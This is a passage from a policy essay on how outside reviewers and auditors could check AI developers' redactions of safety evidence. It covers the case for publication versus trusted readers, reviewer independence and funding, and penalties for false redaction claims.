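Naming the signers could also lead them to redact too much, although Navaie expects it to make them reason carefully. Like government classifiers, they would still have more to fear from a dangerous publication than from a needless redaction. A log of successful challenges would help by making needless redactions embarrassing too.

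Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, with a second person scoring three of them, but did not test the committee or the form. He calls the whole code a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention. He also expects few companies to adopt it alone, because they would take on a burden that their competitors did not, and suggests that journals, funders or regulators require it.

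### Public evidence or a trusted reader

Cotra argues that evidence about the risk of losing control of AI should be as public as possible, and gives three benefits. Legal and social barriers make it hard for companies to share details privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from published reports. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress than a developer's employees do, could join the debate. Publication would also let other researchers judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

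The first benefit is a reason to reject some acceleration claims. A developer may say that it must keep a method secret because rivals would learn from it, but if the method makes AI agents easier to monitor, the public should want rivals to learn it. This reason doesn't apply to a method that only makes models more capable, and many methods probably do some of both.

Cotra accepts that reviewers will have to make some redactions to protect intellectual property. METR's own report on the attack on Hugging Face explained its methods but left out the investigators' code and the instructions they gave to their AI tools. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

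Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential, and that the public would need experts to interpret them anyway. In other industries, independent auditors already read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. They propose that AI developers use such auditors too, publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full one to their boards and sometimes to regulators.

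Developers often object that a reviewer might leak what they read. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions that other industries use, including reading rooms on the company's premises, temporary accounts and logs of every file a reviewer opens. These take staff time and can't stop a reviewer from remembering a useful idea, but they make it much harder to justify refusing every outside reader.

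A trusted reader is enough to settle some questions about a redaction, such as whether the text is already public or whether a label fits it, because two competent people would usually agree on the answer. They are much more likely to disagree about whether the hidden evidence supports a claim of low risk, so Cotra's case for publication is strongest on that question. A good compromise would be for the reader to publish a verdict on every redaction and the developer to publish any evidence that is material and safe to release, even if it is embarrassing.

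A reviewer can compare a redaction with the document the developer provides, but today even a good reviewer may be unable to tell whether that document is complete. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

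If the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, a reviewer who rejects too many redactions may lose the next job, much as METR could lose its access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

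All large developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign reviewers from an approved list. A developer could object to a reviewer who had recently worked for a rival, but could not choose its own. Navaie suggests that funders of safety research set aside 5% to 10% of their budgets for people who try to refute important claims. This would also avoid having the company under review pay its reviewers directly.

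Assigning reviewers is practical only if there are enough good ones, and one report might need several specialists. Reviewers also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer with so little time might check the labels on a few redactions but would have little chance to ask for earlier drafts.

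The body that assigns reviewers would need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This overseer could give two reviewers the same report without telling either about the other. If one accepted 19 of 20 redactions and the other accepted 11, the overseer would know that at least one was applying the wrong standard.

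### Penalties for unfounded claims

According to the Department of Justice, Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1974 to provide for disciplining staff responsible for "arbitrary and capricious" withholding. False claims by AI developers are difficult to deter without frightening staff into publishing something dangerous. If a developer paid a fine whenever a reviewer disagreed with a redaction, it might publish a passage with a 2% chance of enabling an attack, because the fine would be certain and the attack unlikely.

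The penalty should therefore depend on what the developer did wrong. If it gave no proper reason, the reviewer could set a short deadline for it to supply one or publish the text. The reviewer should still be able to extend the deadline if the passage looked dangerous, so that a clerical mistake did not lead to the publication of instructions for a weapon. A developer whose claims repeatedly failed could lose the right to redact first and explain later, and would then need approval before publication, as companies did under the SEC's old rules.

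Fines make more sense for claims that the developer knew were false or made without checking. A regulator would need records to prove this, so it should also penalise a developer for destroying drafts or refusing to hand them over. A developer that makes an honest mistake should only have to correct it, especially if it reported the mistake itself. Otherwise it would have a reason to defend a bad redaction instead of admitting the error when a reviewer first asked.
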